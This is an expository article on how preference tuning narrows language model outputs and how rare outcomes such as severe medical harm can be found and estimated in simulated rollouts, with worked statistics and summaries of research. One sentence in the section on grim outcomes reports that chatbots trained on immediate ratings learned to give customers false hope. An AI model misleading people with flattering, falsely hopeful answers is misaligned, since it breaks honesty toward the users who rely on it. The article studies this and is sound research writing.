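Preference tuning raises the odds of the vote to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1 for both RLHF and DPO, so the power is between 10 and 100. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either response and 80% of raters choose y₁, so the odds of the vote are 4 to 1. At β = 0.1, the odds become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, and the tuned model gives y₁ 99.9999% of the time. At β = 0.01, the tuned model gives y₁ about 98% of the time even if only 51% of raters choose it.

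The calculation shows which way preference tuning pushes probabilities and how strongly, but the shift measured in a trained model could be much smaller. Developers often stop training early, and a reward model may fail to capture small differences between responses.

The tuned model's probabilities also depend on the reference model's. Xiao and colleagues show that at β = 1 the tuned model matches the proportions of raters who prefer each response only if the reference model gives the responses equal probability. If the reference model gives one response 99% and 80% of raters prefer the other, the tuned model still gives the first about 96%. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse". They sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and found that the model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, perhaps because responses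 differ in length and longer texts are much less probable.

Both papers judge a tuned model by whether its answers match the division of opinion among raters. A simulator needs to match how often outcomes happen, which raters' preferences don't measure. If 80% of raters prefer the story of a recovery to the story of a burst appendix, that doesn't show how often either happens. This makes the papers' remedies hard to apply to a simulator. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two separately weighted parts, one that rewards variety and one that keeps the model near the reference. Their method produced more varied answers than DPO with less damage to quality. But if the weight on variety is twice the other and all rewards are equal, the best solution is the square root of the reference probabilities, rescaled, and the probability of severe harm rises from 1% to about 7%.

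### A preference for typical text

So far the reward has been an arbitrary number. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), a paper named after the prompting method it proposes, argues that rewards lean in a predictable direction. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and psychologists have found that ease of processing also makes statements seem truer. Raters would then favour typical responses even when other responses are just as good. The paper calls this typicality bias and writes the reward as:

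r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the real usefulness of the response, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. The reference model's log probability stands in for typicality. Substituting this reward into the best solution turns exp(α log π_ref / β) into π_ref raised to the power α/β. The noise term cancels in the rescaling, and the result is:

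π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the distribution. Among equally useful responses, the bias moves probability towards those that were already likely. The equal-reward case, which looked harmless for a simulator, would then seldom occur, because less likely stories would receive lower rewards.

*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias using HelpSteer, a set of responses rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compares 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and checks whether the more typical response gets the higher helpfulness rating. Typicality is measured with two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. The estimates of α are 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of about 0.07. At these values, a one-standard-deviation advantage in typicality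 raises the odds of the higher rating by 42% to 47%. With all 28,283 pairs and a statistical adjustment for correctness, the estimates of α fall to between 0.46 and 0.49.

A second test evaluated five base models on four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred response a higher probability than the other response in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset, which is modestly above the 50% expected by chance. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one dataset, so the results don't reflect only human taste.

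The HelpSteer result is good evidence that typical responses get higher ratings, but weaker evidence that raters like typicality for its own sake. One of two equally correct answers may be clearer, more complete or closer to what the user asked, and a base model may also assign that answer a higher probability. The regression would count the resulting difference in ratings as bias. The test also doesn't compare a model trained with the bias to one trained without it, so it cannot show how much of the observed narrowing the bias causes.

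The formula also uses the log probability of the whole response, whereas the regression uses the average per token, and this difference changes γ a great deal. Inserting α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 directly would give γ = 6.7. If every response were 200 tokens long, however, the weight on the total log probability would be 0.57/200, or about 0.003, which gives a γ of about 1.03 at β = 0.1 and 1.29 at β = 0.01. With those exponents, the probability of severe harm in the example with three medical outcomes falls from 1% to 0.89% and 0.29%, respectively. So the test supports sharpening but doesn't establish that it is severe.

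Narrowing is not universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, give answers that vary more than the human answers they should match.

### The medical example, worked twice

Suppose the reference model's probabilities match the true chances, and typicality bias is strong enough to give γ = 2, which requires α = β in the units of the formula. Squaring the three chances gives 0.81, 0.0081 and 0.0001, and dividing each by their sum, 0.8182, gives the new chances. The chance of severe harm falls to 0.0001/0.8182, or about 0.012%.

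Now suppose there is no typicality bias, but the severe story gets a reward 1 lower than the other two, and β = 0.5. Its probability is multiplied by exp(−1/0.5), which is about 0.135. The three weights are then 0.9, 0.09 and 0.00135, and after rescaling them to sum to 1, the probability of severe harm is about 0.14%.

| | True chances | Sharpening, γ = 2 | Severe story scores 1 lower, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
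| No harm | 90% | 99.0% | 90.8% |
| Minor harm | 9% | 0.99% | 9.1% |
| Severe harm | 1% | 0.012% | 0.14% |
| Severe cases | 1 in 100 | 1 in 8,200 | 1 in 730 |
| Expected harm | 1.09 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The last row uses the same made-up harm values as before. Sharpening and a penalty on severe stories both make the advice look much safer than it is. Sharpening also removes most of the minor harms, while the penalty leaves the ratio of minor harm to no harm unchanged. Someone who counted only minor harms would therefore notice the distortion from sharpening but not the one from the penalty.

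A β of 0.5 is high compared with the values that Slocum and colleagues report. At β = 0.1, the same reward gap would leave about one severe case in 2.2 million rollouts.

The first calculation also treats each outcome as a single response, but many different texts can end in the same outcome, and sharpening acts on the texts. If an outcome with total probability P is spread evenly over N texts, squaring gives each text a weight of (P/N)² and the outcome a total weight of P²/N. If recoveries were spread over 90 equally likely texts, minor harms over 9, and severe harm over one, every text would have a probability of 1%, and squaring would change nothing. If each outcome had the same number of texts, the figures in the table would hold. If severe harm were spread over more texts than recoveries, because things can go wrong in many ways, its probability would fall below 0.012%.

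### Do raters dislike grim outcomes?

The second calculation assumes that a severe story receives a lower reward. This is an inference, and no experiment described here tests it on simulated outcomes. Raters plausibly mark down a story in which a patient is badly hurt because it is unpleasant or seems alarmist. But a careful rater might prefer a story that includes the danger, and then tuning would make severe cases too common.

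Some evidence suggests that reward models favor cheerful text. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had ten reward models score individual tokens as answers to a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever. Tokens with positive meanings scored higher, and eight of the ten models distinguished more sharply among degrees of positive feeling than among degrees of negative feeling. But positive words are better answers to that prompt, so the result is little evidence of how reward models would score answers to a prompt that asks what happened to a patient.

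*RLHS* is closer in one respect, because it found that chatbots trained on immediate ratings learned to give customers false hope. But its experiments concern product advice, where the rater sees the advice before the result. A rater who judges a simulated result has less reason to reward false hope.

*SoundnessBench* (2026) provides some evidence that preference tuning is not the only source of optimism in models' answers. It tests whether models can recognise weak research proposals, and finds that they are far too optimistic. The base version of one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, recognised 19.0% of the unsound proposals and the instruction-tuned version 19.2%, so this model's optimism was already present before instruction tuning. When the prompt demanded harsh judgments, both versions became too pessimistic, and the base version rejected almost everything. This comparison covers only one model,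 and judging a proposal is a different task from writing what happens to a patient. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every overly optimistic answer comes from preference tuning, since a base model that learned from cheerful text could produce too few severe cases even without tuning.

Even a slight preference among raters can make an outcome much less likely. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 1 in the example corresponds to only 73% of raters preferring the milder story. If just 55% preferred it, the gap would be about 0.2, which at β = 0.1 would still reduce the odds of severe harm more than sevenfold.

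### A possible outcome can still be too rare to find

Some researchers argue that the KL penalty prevents collapse. Korbak and colleagues credit it with preserving the fluency and diversity of the original model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues formally that if rewards are finite and the reference model gives every action a non-zero probability, the optimal policy does too, because multiplying a positive number by exp(r/β) never yields zero. The paper concludes that the model cannot collapse to a deterministic or "low-support" distribution.

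A KL penalty does prevent tuning from reducing any outcome's probability to zero, but this guarantee is very weak. A language model computes its token probabilities by exponentiating scores and rescaling them, so any finite scores give every token a positive probability, with or without the penalty. Someone drawing rollouts needs to know how large an outcome's probability is. In the γ = 2 example, severe harm is still possible, but 100 rollouts contain an average of only 0.012 severe cases.

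Tuned models show gaps of this size. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts for which every option should be equally likely. More than 94% of calls gave the same option. On some prompts the gap between the options' scores was over 14, which corresponds to odds of more than a million to one, although every option still had a nonzero probability.

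Top-p sampling can make a rare outcome impossible to sample. If a single token decides the medical outcome, a top-p of 0.95 excludes severe harm even when the model gives it its true probability of 1%. After sharpening with γ = 2, the probability of "no harm" rises to 99%. That alone exceeds the cutoff, so sampling also excludes minor harm, and every rollout ends in recovery.

### Narrowing by imitation

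None of these formulas explains the large losses that Karouzos and colleagues measured at SFT, since SFT uses neither a reward nor a KL penalty. SFT trains a model to imitate examples, so narrow examples produce a narrow model. If a tuned model with a severe-harm rate of 0.012% writes 1,000 stories about stomach aches to train a second model, those stories will probably include no severe case. The second model can then match its examples perfectly and learn to write no severe cases.

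Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think line's loss of variety at SFT to its two teachers, whose answers resemble one another. Over its full training, the line lost 78% of its variety on questions about contested values and 79% on TruthfulQA, more than on other kinds of task. The researchers suggest that two teachers cannot represent the range of perspectives that such questions need.

Researchers can sometimes trace a stock story to specific training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno found the source of a recurring story about a man called Elias and a lighthouse in 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. The same paper cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO removed it, the opposite of the pattern in the Think line. The two results are compatible if the effect of SFT depends on how varied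 its examples are.

Developers also select their examples, and selection can remove rare cases that the teachers did write. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) shows this with simple simulated distributions. A model is fitted to data and generates new data, a filter keeps the new data that resembles a reference set, and the model learns again from what the filter kept. When the new data replaced the old, a small group in the original data disappeared completely with samples of 100 and 300, and almost completely with 500. When the old data stayed in the mix, the small group shrank but survived. Language model developers usually go through fewer such rounds, so rare cases may not disappear at the same rate, but a filter that rejects unusual medical stories would also make them rarer in the training data.

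The effects of imitation and preference tuning multiply, because the reference model in preference tuning is typically the model after SFT. Suppose the true rate of severe harm is 1%, but after SFT the model produces it in only 0.1% of rollouts. The KL penalty then keeps the model close to 0.1% rather than 1%. If severe stories also receive a reward 1 point lower than other stories, and β is 0.5, the rate falls to about 0.014%, or one rollout in 7,400.

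## How many samples a rare outcome takes, and what finding none means

Depending on how tuning has changed its probabilities, a simulator might write severe harm into one rollout in 100, one in 730 or one in 8,200. Someone who draws 100 rollouts and finds no severe harm can't tell which of these rates their simulator has.

### The chance of at least one hit

Let p be the probability that one rollout ends in severe harm. The rollout misses with probability 1 − p. If the rollouts are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

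P(at least one hit) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 100 rollouts, the chance of seeing no severe case is 0.99^100, or about 37%, even if the simulator is perfectly accurate.

For a 95% chance of a hit, (1 − p)^n must be 0.05 or less. Taking logarithms gives:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* to study how often models reproduce passages from their training data. They estimate that detecting a 1% event takes about 300 samples.

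The table applies both formulas to the medical example, with the probabilities worked out earlier for sharpening and for a lower reward on severe stories:

| Simulator | Severe harm per rollout | Chance of a hit in 100 rollouts | Rollouts for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chances | 1% | 63% | 299 |
| Severe story scores 1 lower, β = 0.5 | 0.14% | 13% | about 2,200 |
| Sharpened, γ = 2 | 0.012% | 1.2% | about 24,500 |

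At 500 tokens each, 24,500 rollouts come to about 12 million tokens. That may be affordable for one important decision, but comparing 1,000 pieces of advice would take about 12 billion tokens.

The formula assumes independent rollouts. To save money, someone might write one opening and continue it 100 times. If the pain is already fading in that opening, all 100 continuations will probably miss, and the real chance of at least one hit will be lower than the formula gives.

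### What zero hits shows

Suppose that 100 rollouts contain no severe case. The same formula then gives an upper bound on p. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a drug trial records no case of some side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that regulators expect companies to apply it. The 3 is for 95% confidence and becomes 4.6 for 99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a general formula that allows other levels.

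If the outcome appears in none of 100 rollouts, the upper bound on p is 3%. If p were higher than that, fewer than 5% of sets of 100 rollouts would lack the outcome. The bound is not an estimate of p, which could be much lower. Finding none also does little to distinguish the simulators in the table, because that result is only 2.7 times as likely from the sharpened simulator as from the accurate one.

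*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless because no adverse events were detected. It advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The same questions apply to rollouts. If a classifier recognises only half of the severe cases, the bound doubles to 6%. If every rollout stops the next morning, none can show an appendix that bursts on the fourth day.

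Unlike a drug trial's bound, which applies to patients like those in the trial, a bound computed from rollouts applies only to the model that produced them. If a user draws 1,000 rollouts from the sharpened simulator, there is an 88% chance that none is severe, in which case the rule of three puts the model's rate below 0.3%. That bound is correct for the model, whose rate is 0.012%, but the true rate of severe harm is 1%, more than three times the bound, so the user would be wrong to apply it to patients.

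### More rollouts from a biased simulator

Drawing more rollouts reduces sampling noise but does nothing about a simulator that has the wrong probabilities. Let p_m be the model's probability of severe harm and p_w the probability in the world. If someone uses the share of severe rollouts to estimate p_w, the average squared error is:

(p_m − p_w)² + p_m(1 − p_m)/n

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. The square root of the whole expression gives the typical error, shown here in percentage points for a true rate of 1%:

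| Rollouts | Accurate simulator | Sharpened simulator, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

With 100 rollouts, the accurate simulator's estimate is so noisy that it is as bad as the sharpened simulator's biased one. Increasing to 10,000 rollouts greatly improves the accurate simulator's estimate, but the sharpened simulator's estimate only becomes more stable and remains biased.

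Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured both kinds of error in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast how often a new model would behave in 20 unwanted ways after release. They took the beginnings of real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the unwanted replies. After release, they counted again in real use. Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2.

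Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real environment, such as tools that behaved differently. They calculate that the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulated environment had been faithful. A bigger sample would mostly have made the 1.7 figure more precise. They could discover the error because the forecast was about a model's own behaviour, which they could count after release. Checking a medical simulator this way would require following patients.

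### Finding an outcome and estimating its probability

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) treats finding rare outputs and estimating their probability as separate tasks. One severe rollout is enough to show a doctor how the advice might go wrong, but comparing the advice with an alternative also requires estimating how often that happens.

Estimating takes far more rollouts. The standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is:

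√((1 − p) / (n × p))

For small p, the standard error as a fraction of p is about 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of hits, so a standard error of 10% of p takes about 100 hits. That requires about 9,900 rollouts at p = 1%, and about 818,000 for the sharpened simulator. The 299 rollouts that make at least one hit likely at p = 1% produce only about three hits on average, which gives a standard error of 58% of p. Cooper and colleagues say that reliably estimating a probability of 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples, which is also 100 expected hits.

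False alarms also do more damage to an estimate than to a search. In 100,000 rollouts from the sharpened simulator, about 12 are severe. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless rollout in 1,000 would add about 100 false alarms. Someone looking for an example can read the flagged rollouts and discard the false ones, but an automatic count would be about nine times the true number.

Some search methods take less computation than drawing complete samples. Cooper and colleagues keep the 20 most likely partial texts at each step, extend them, and add up the exact probabilities of the finished texts that match the target. The sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the target's probability. For one passage with a probability of about 1%, the sum was 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples, and computing it took roughly as much computation as drawing 20. This works because a memorised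 passage is among the most likely continuations. For a prompt about a stomach ache, the same search would probably miss severe harm altogether, because the most likely continuations describe recovery.

Dorman and colleagues instead steered the sampling towards unusual texts. They used a very small model trained on children's stories and looked for stories that a standard readability formula scores as hard to read. Ordinary sampling produced 4.2 million texts but no examples at many of the extreme scores. Their method cuts a finished text at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours extreme scores. With about the same number of generated tokens, it produced examples across the missing range.

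Many of the hardest texts were one syllable repeated dozens of times, to which the model assigned quite high probability. So a search through a model's unlikely outputs may find the model's own quirks, and someone who finds a severe rollout this way still has to judge whether it could happen to a patient.

### Importance sampling

Steered sampling produces rare outcomes too often by design, so the share of hits no longer estimates the model's probability. Importance sampling corrects for this. Call the model of interest π, and let q be the proposal distribution, which someone samples from in its place. Let h(y) be 1 if the text y ends in severe harm and 0 otherwise. The probability of severe harm under π is then:

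p = Σ π(y) h(y) = Σ q(y) × (π(y) / q(y)) × h(y)

The second sum is an average over texts drawn from q, so n such texts give the estimate:

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ), where w(y) = π(y) / q(y)

Each severe text counts as its weight w instead of 1. Suppose a proposal writes severe harm half the time, and π does so 1% of the time. If both produce the same mix of severe texts, each severe text has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. A hundred rollouts from the proposal contain about 50 severe texts, so the estimate is about 50 × 0.02 / 100 = 1%. Its standard error is 10% of p, and direct sampling would need 9,900 rollouts to match that.

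The method fails when the proposal almost never produces the outcome. If someone samples from the sharpened simulator to estimate the original model's probability, a severe case has a weight of 0.01/0.000122, or about 82. With 100 rollouts, there is a 98.8% chance of no hits, which gives an estimate of zero. One hit gives an estimate of 82%. The average over many repetitions is the correct 1%, but no single set of 100 rollouts can give an estimate close to that. A standard error of 10% again takes 818,000 rollouts, about 83 times as many as sampling the original model directly.

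Reweighting also can't recover outputs that the proposal distribution never produces. If top-p sampling has dropped the token that leads to severe harm, the weight for those outputs would divide by zero, and the estimate stays at zero no matter how many rollouts you draw.

Long texts add another difficulty, because a text's weight is the product of the ratios at every token. If π gives each of 200 tokens 5% more probability than q does, the weight is about 17,000. If it gives each 5% less, the weight is about 0.00004. One or two texts can therefore dominate the sum. A common check is the effective sample size, (Σ w)² / Σ w². Fifty hits with equal weights have an effective size of 50, but if one has a weight of 100 and the others 1 each, the effective size is about 2.

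Importance sampling can't reweight a simulator's rollouts to match the chances that real patients face unless we already know those chances. The formula requires a target distribution π whose probabilities someone can compute, which in practice means another model.

### What estimators achieve on language models

Research on these estimators has advanced quickly since 2024. All of it measures how often a model does something, and an estimate counts as successful if it agrees with a much larger sample from the same model.

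Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up an early benchmark for estimating how often a model given random inputs ranks a particular token as its top choice. They used tiny models of one, two and four layers, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, as measured on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimator could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

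Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with methods that can estimate an event's probability without sampling the event. One of these methods splits the model's internal state on each input into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them across inputs, so 65,536 real states yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat plain sampling. However, the experiment differs greatly from rollouts because it concerns a single token and inputs whose tokens are independent.

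It also exposed a problem with scoring. Wu and Hilton's measure of error, for a true probability p and an estimate p̂, is p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, one ten times too high costs 1.4, and an estimate of zero costs infinity. To avoid the infinity they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite:

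L(p, p̂) = ∫ (t − p) (t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂

The small constant ε keeps the penalty for a zero estimate finite, and α sets how much larger the penalty is for an underestimate than for an overestimate. At α = 1.5 the two penalties are about equal. An estimator still gets its best score by giving the true probability.

The best estimator on Wu and Hilton's benchmark depended on α. When α weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally, a new method by Parulekar and Liu did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombination method did best because it tends to overestimate. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Someone checking medical advice would probably accept some overestimates to avoid missing a severe harm, and should choose an estimator on that basis.

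In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model's complete response to a fixed prompt has some property, as judged by another model. Working with complete responses makes their method more relevant to rollouts. Their proposal is a version of the same model adjusted to produce the property more often. To keep the weights stable, they mix the original model's probabilities into the proposal at every token, which limits how large each ratio can get. They can also return to the original model after the opening tokens, so each remaining token contributes a ratio of exactly 1.

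On the benchmarks Angell and colleagues used, these estimates matched those from 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, where direct sampling would have only a 5% chance of even one hit. The comparison is weakest for the rarest cases, because at a probability of one in 10,000, the 10,000 direct samples contain only one hit on average, and the researchers left out prompts with no hits in those samples.

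They also found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude. A very precise estimate for one description of a stomach ache may therefore be a poor guide to the probability for the next patient's description. The method needs access to the model's weights, and any errors the judge makes carry over into the estimate.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use no separate proposal in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They generate many texts in parallel, pausing at intervals to group the unfinished texts by how close they seem to the rare event. At each pause, they copy texts in sparse groups and drop some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. Any grouping gives an estimate that is correct on average, but a bad grouping makes the estimate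 very noisy.

Their main test used 14,336 samples to estimate the probability of an event that occurs about once in 80,000 samples. The best version of their method was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, but poorly chosen groups made the method worse than direct sampling. Averaged over 40 runs, the best version's estimate was within about 4% of the reference, while the estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was about 35% off. That gap may be due to chance, because estimates from single runs varied by more than the probability itself. The reference is also uncertain, since the event occurred only about 13 times in the roughly one million samples used to calculate it.

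A clearer advantage appears when someone changes the definition of the event after sampling, for example by counting any hospital stay as severe instead of only a burst appendix. Liu and colleagues tested this by widening the event until it was more than six times as common and reusing the old samples. The better versions of their method were off by 1% to 2%. The two methods with purpose-built proposals were off by about 60%, because those proposals had concentrated on the original event.

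Another approach divides one rare event into several more common steps. For instance, a probability of 0.012% could be the product of 10% for the pain worsening, 10% for a fever then starting, 10% for the patient then delaying, and 12% for the appendix then bursting. Each of those is easy to estimate from a few hundred samples that reached the previous step. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use this approach to estimate how often random prompts provoke extremely long or repetitive answers. Their method needs no access to the model's internals and worked with as few as 200 evaluations. They caution that their figures depend on an artificial distribution of prompts and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in actual use.

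Sampling in steps works only if the outcome can be reached gradually. Answer length rises gradually, so a sampler can target longer and longer answers. If severe harm appears suddenly in stories that otherwise look like recoveries, no intermediate score will guide the sampler to it. Dorman and colleagues say the same of their own method, which needs a score that changes smoothly.

The largest reductions in computation so far are for a narrower problem, estimating the expected number of times a given string of tokens appears in a model's text. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) reports an estimator that matched the precision of direct sampling with at most 0.8% of the computation for half of the strings tested. The reductions were greatest for rare strings, and some common ones took more computation than direct sampling. But stories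 can describe the same severe harm in many different words, so counting one string would not measure the probability that a story describes that harm.

### Extrapolating to more prompts

When many prompts matter, evaluators can also extrapolate from the ones they have tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of a behaviour for each of a few hundred prompts, then forecasts the highest probability among many thousands. The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes how the largest values in a sample grow with its size.

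They convert each prompt's probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall in a straight line:

ln P(score > ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores. To forecast the worst of N prompts, they calculate the score that one in N prompts should exceed, −(ln N + b)/a, and convert it back into a probability.

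In tests that used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the value for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, the extreme-value method was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. The extreme-value forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and they depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to score highest.

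For the medical simulator, this method could use tests on 1,000 pieces of advice to forecast the highest rate of severe harm among 100,000. It would not find the missing outcomes of any one piece of advice. It also needs a probability above zero for its highest-scoring prompts, since ln 0 is undefined. Most of the tests by Jones and colleagues avoided zeros by computing the exact probability of one fixed text. The tests that estimated probabilities by repeated sampling drew 100 outputs per prompt, and 500 where too few prompts had produced a hit. At the sharpened simulator's rate of 0.012%, even 500 rollouts would produce no hits 94% of the time.

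## Whether simulated people and crises vary less than real ones

The estimators described so far measure how often a model produces an outcome. To tell whether the model's outcomes vary as much as real ones, researchers also need a record of what people did in the same situation. Surveys and psychology experiments provide many such records, and researchers increasingly use language models in place of human participants.

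### Simulated survey answers

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared human and simulated answers in four public datasets. For each dataset, a model received a persona, which is a description of a real participant, and predicted that person's answers. The researchers put the answers on a scale from 0 to 100. For each question, they divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the human answers, so a ratio of 1 means both vary equally. They also compared the effective number of answer options used, calculated as the exponential of the entropy.

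| Dataset | Model | Questions | Median ratio of standard deviations | Median ratio of effective options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocSci210, a set of social science experiments | Qwen2.5-14B, further trained on such experiments | 556 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Twin-2K-500, a long survey | GPT-4.1-mini | 49 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Megastudy, new studies with people from the same pool | GPT-4.1 | 133 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
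| ANES, a US election survey | GPT-3 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

The model gave every participant the same answer on 28 of the SocSci210 questions. The median of 0.49 excludes these questions, and including them would lower it slightly. The ANES result comes from only four questions in a different survey, so we can't attribute it to GPT-3 predating OpenAI's preference-tuned assistants.

The simulated answers also had the wrong shape. Ahn and colleagues compared skewness, which shows which side of the average has the longer tail. As a benchmark, they squeezed the human answers until their mean and spread matched those of the simulated ones. In SocSci210, the skewness of the squeezed answers correlated at 0.63 with that of the original human answers, while the skewness of the simulated answers correlated at −0.03. The simulation therefore gave essentially no information about where the unusual answers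 lay, which is a more serious problem than a narrow spread for someone looking for rare outcomes.

A ratio of standard deviations, like embedding distance and the Vendi score, is a poor guide to how often any one rare outcome appears. If the medical outcomes are scored 0, 1 and 2 in order of severity, a simulator that produces them 80%, 20% and 0% of the time has a ratio of 1.16, even though it never produces a severe case. A simulator that omits minor harm but produces severe harm at its true rate (99%, 0% and 1%) has a ratio of only 0.58.

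### Customers who buy nothing

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeated an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010 with ten language models, which are unlikely to have seen it in training. In the original experiment, 52 people in their twenties imagined a weekly shop under 12 promotions. Each promotion applied a coupon, a quantity discount, a free gift or a prize draw to one of three brands of instant noodles. The participants said whether they would buy any noodles, which brand, and how many packs. The models answered the same questions using personas based on the participants.

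For the number of packs, Moon and colleagues measured the error in the average and the distance between the whole distributions. The distance is the average number of packs by which answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They also calculated both figures for two simple predictors built from the human answers:

| Predictor | Error in the average | Distance between distributions |
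|---|---|---|
| Human answers pooled over all promotions | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.73 | 1.81 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Everyone buys the human average | 0 | 2.67 |

Of the ten models, Qwen3-VL-8B came closest to the human averages, but its distribution was almost three times as far from the human one as the pooled answers were. Anyone who checked only the averages would have chosen this model and missed the difference in distribution. But the pooled answers are a demanding standard, because the promotions changed people's behaviour only modestly. On brand choice, several models did clearly better than the pooled answers.

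The published error figures imply that people declined to buy about 4.8% of the time. Four of the ten models predicted a purchase every time, under every promotion. Their average error was only 4.8 percentage points, but all of it came from never predicting a refusal.

### Other reasons for narrow results

Neither study shows that preference tuning caused the narrowing, because neither compares a tuned model with its base model. The SocSci210 model's training also differed from training an assistant to please its users, because its developers applied DPO to an already tuned model using data from social science experiments.

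Sampling settings also affect how much simulated answers vary. For the three newer models, Ahn and colleagues used predictions made at temperature zero, where a model always gives its most likely answer, so chance adds no variation. People are less consistent. When participants in Twin-2K-500 answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, only 61% of the variance around each question's average was stable. A simulator that reproduced only each person's stable answer would have a ratio of about √0.61, or 0.78.

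A persona contains much less information than that. Ahn and colleagues trained a regression on the records behind the personas, and it explained 15% of the variance. For an ordinary regression with that accuracy, the ratio of the predictions' standard deviation to that of the real outcomes is about √0.15, or 0.39. Best guesses about people should therefore vary much less than the people do, and the ratio of 0.58 could arise without any collapse in the model's underlying distribution. Averaging ten independent answers for each persona also reduces variation, because it shrinks the random part of the standard deviation by a factor of about three.

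Prompts can also narrow results. Moon and colleagues' example prompt told the model to answer consistently with its previous responses. They also found that asking for written reasoning made the simulated distributions match the human ones slightly less well. The average distance between them, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.264 without reasoning, 0.286 with free reasoning and 0.290 with structured reasoning. They suggest that reasoning commits a model to one justification and so to fewer answers.

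### Comparisons that share a base model

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of this difficulty by comparing tuned models with their own base models. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of hundreds of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants. For each choice a participant made, the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to that choice.

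The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for models trained to reason. But it has grown in the Qwen family, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Adding details such as the participant's age and nationality made almost no difference to the predictions.

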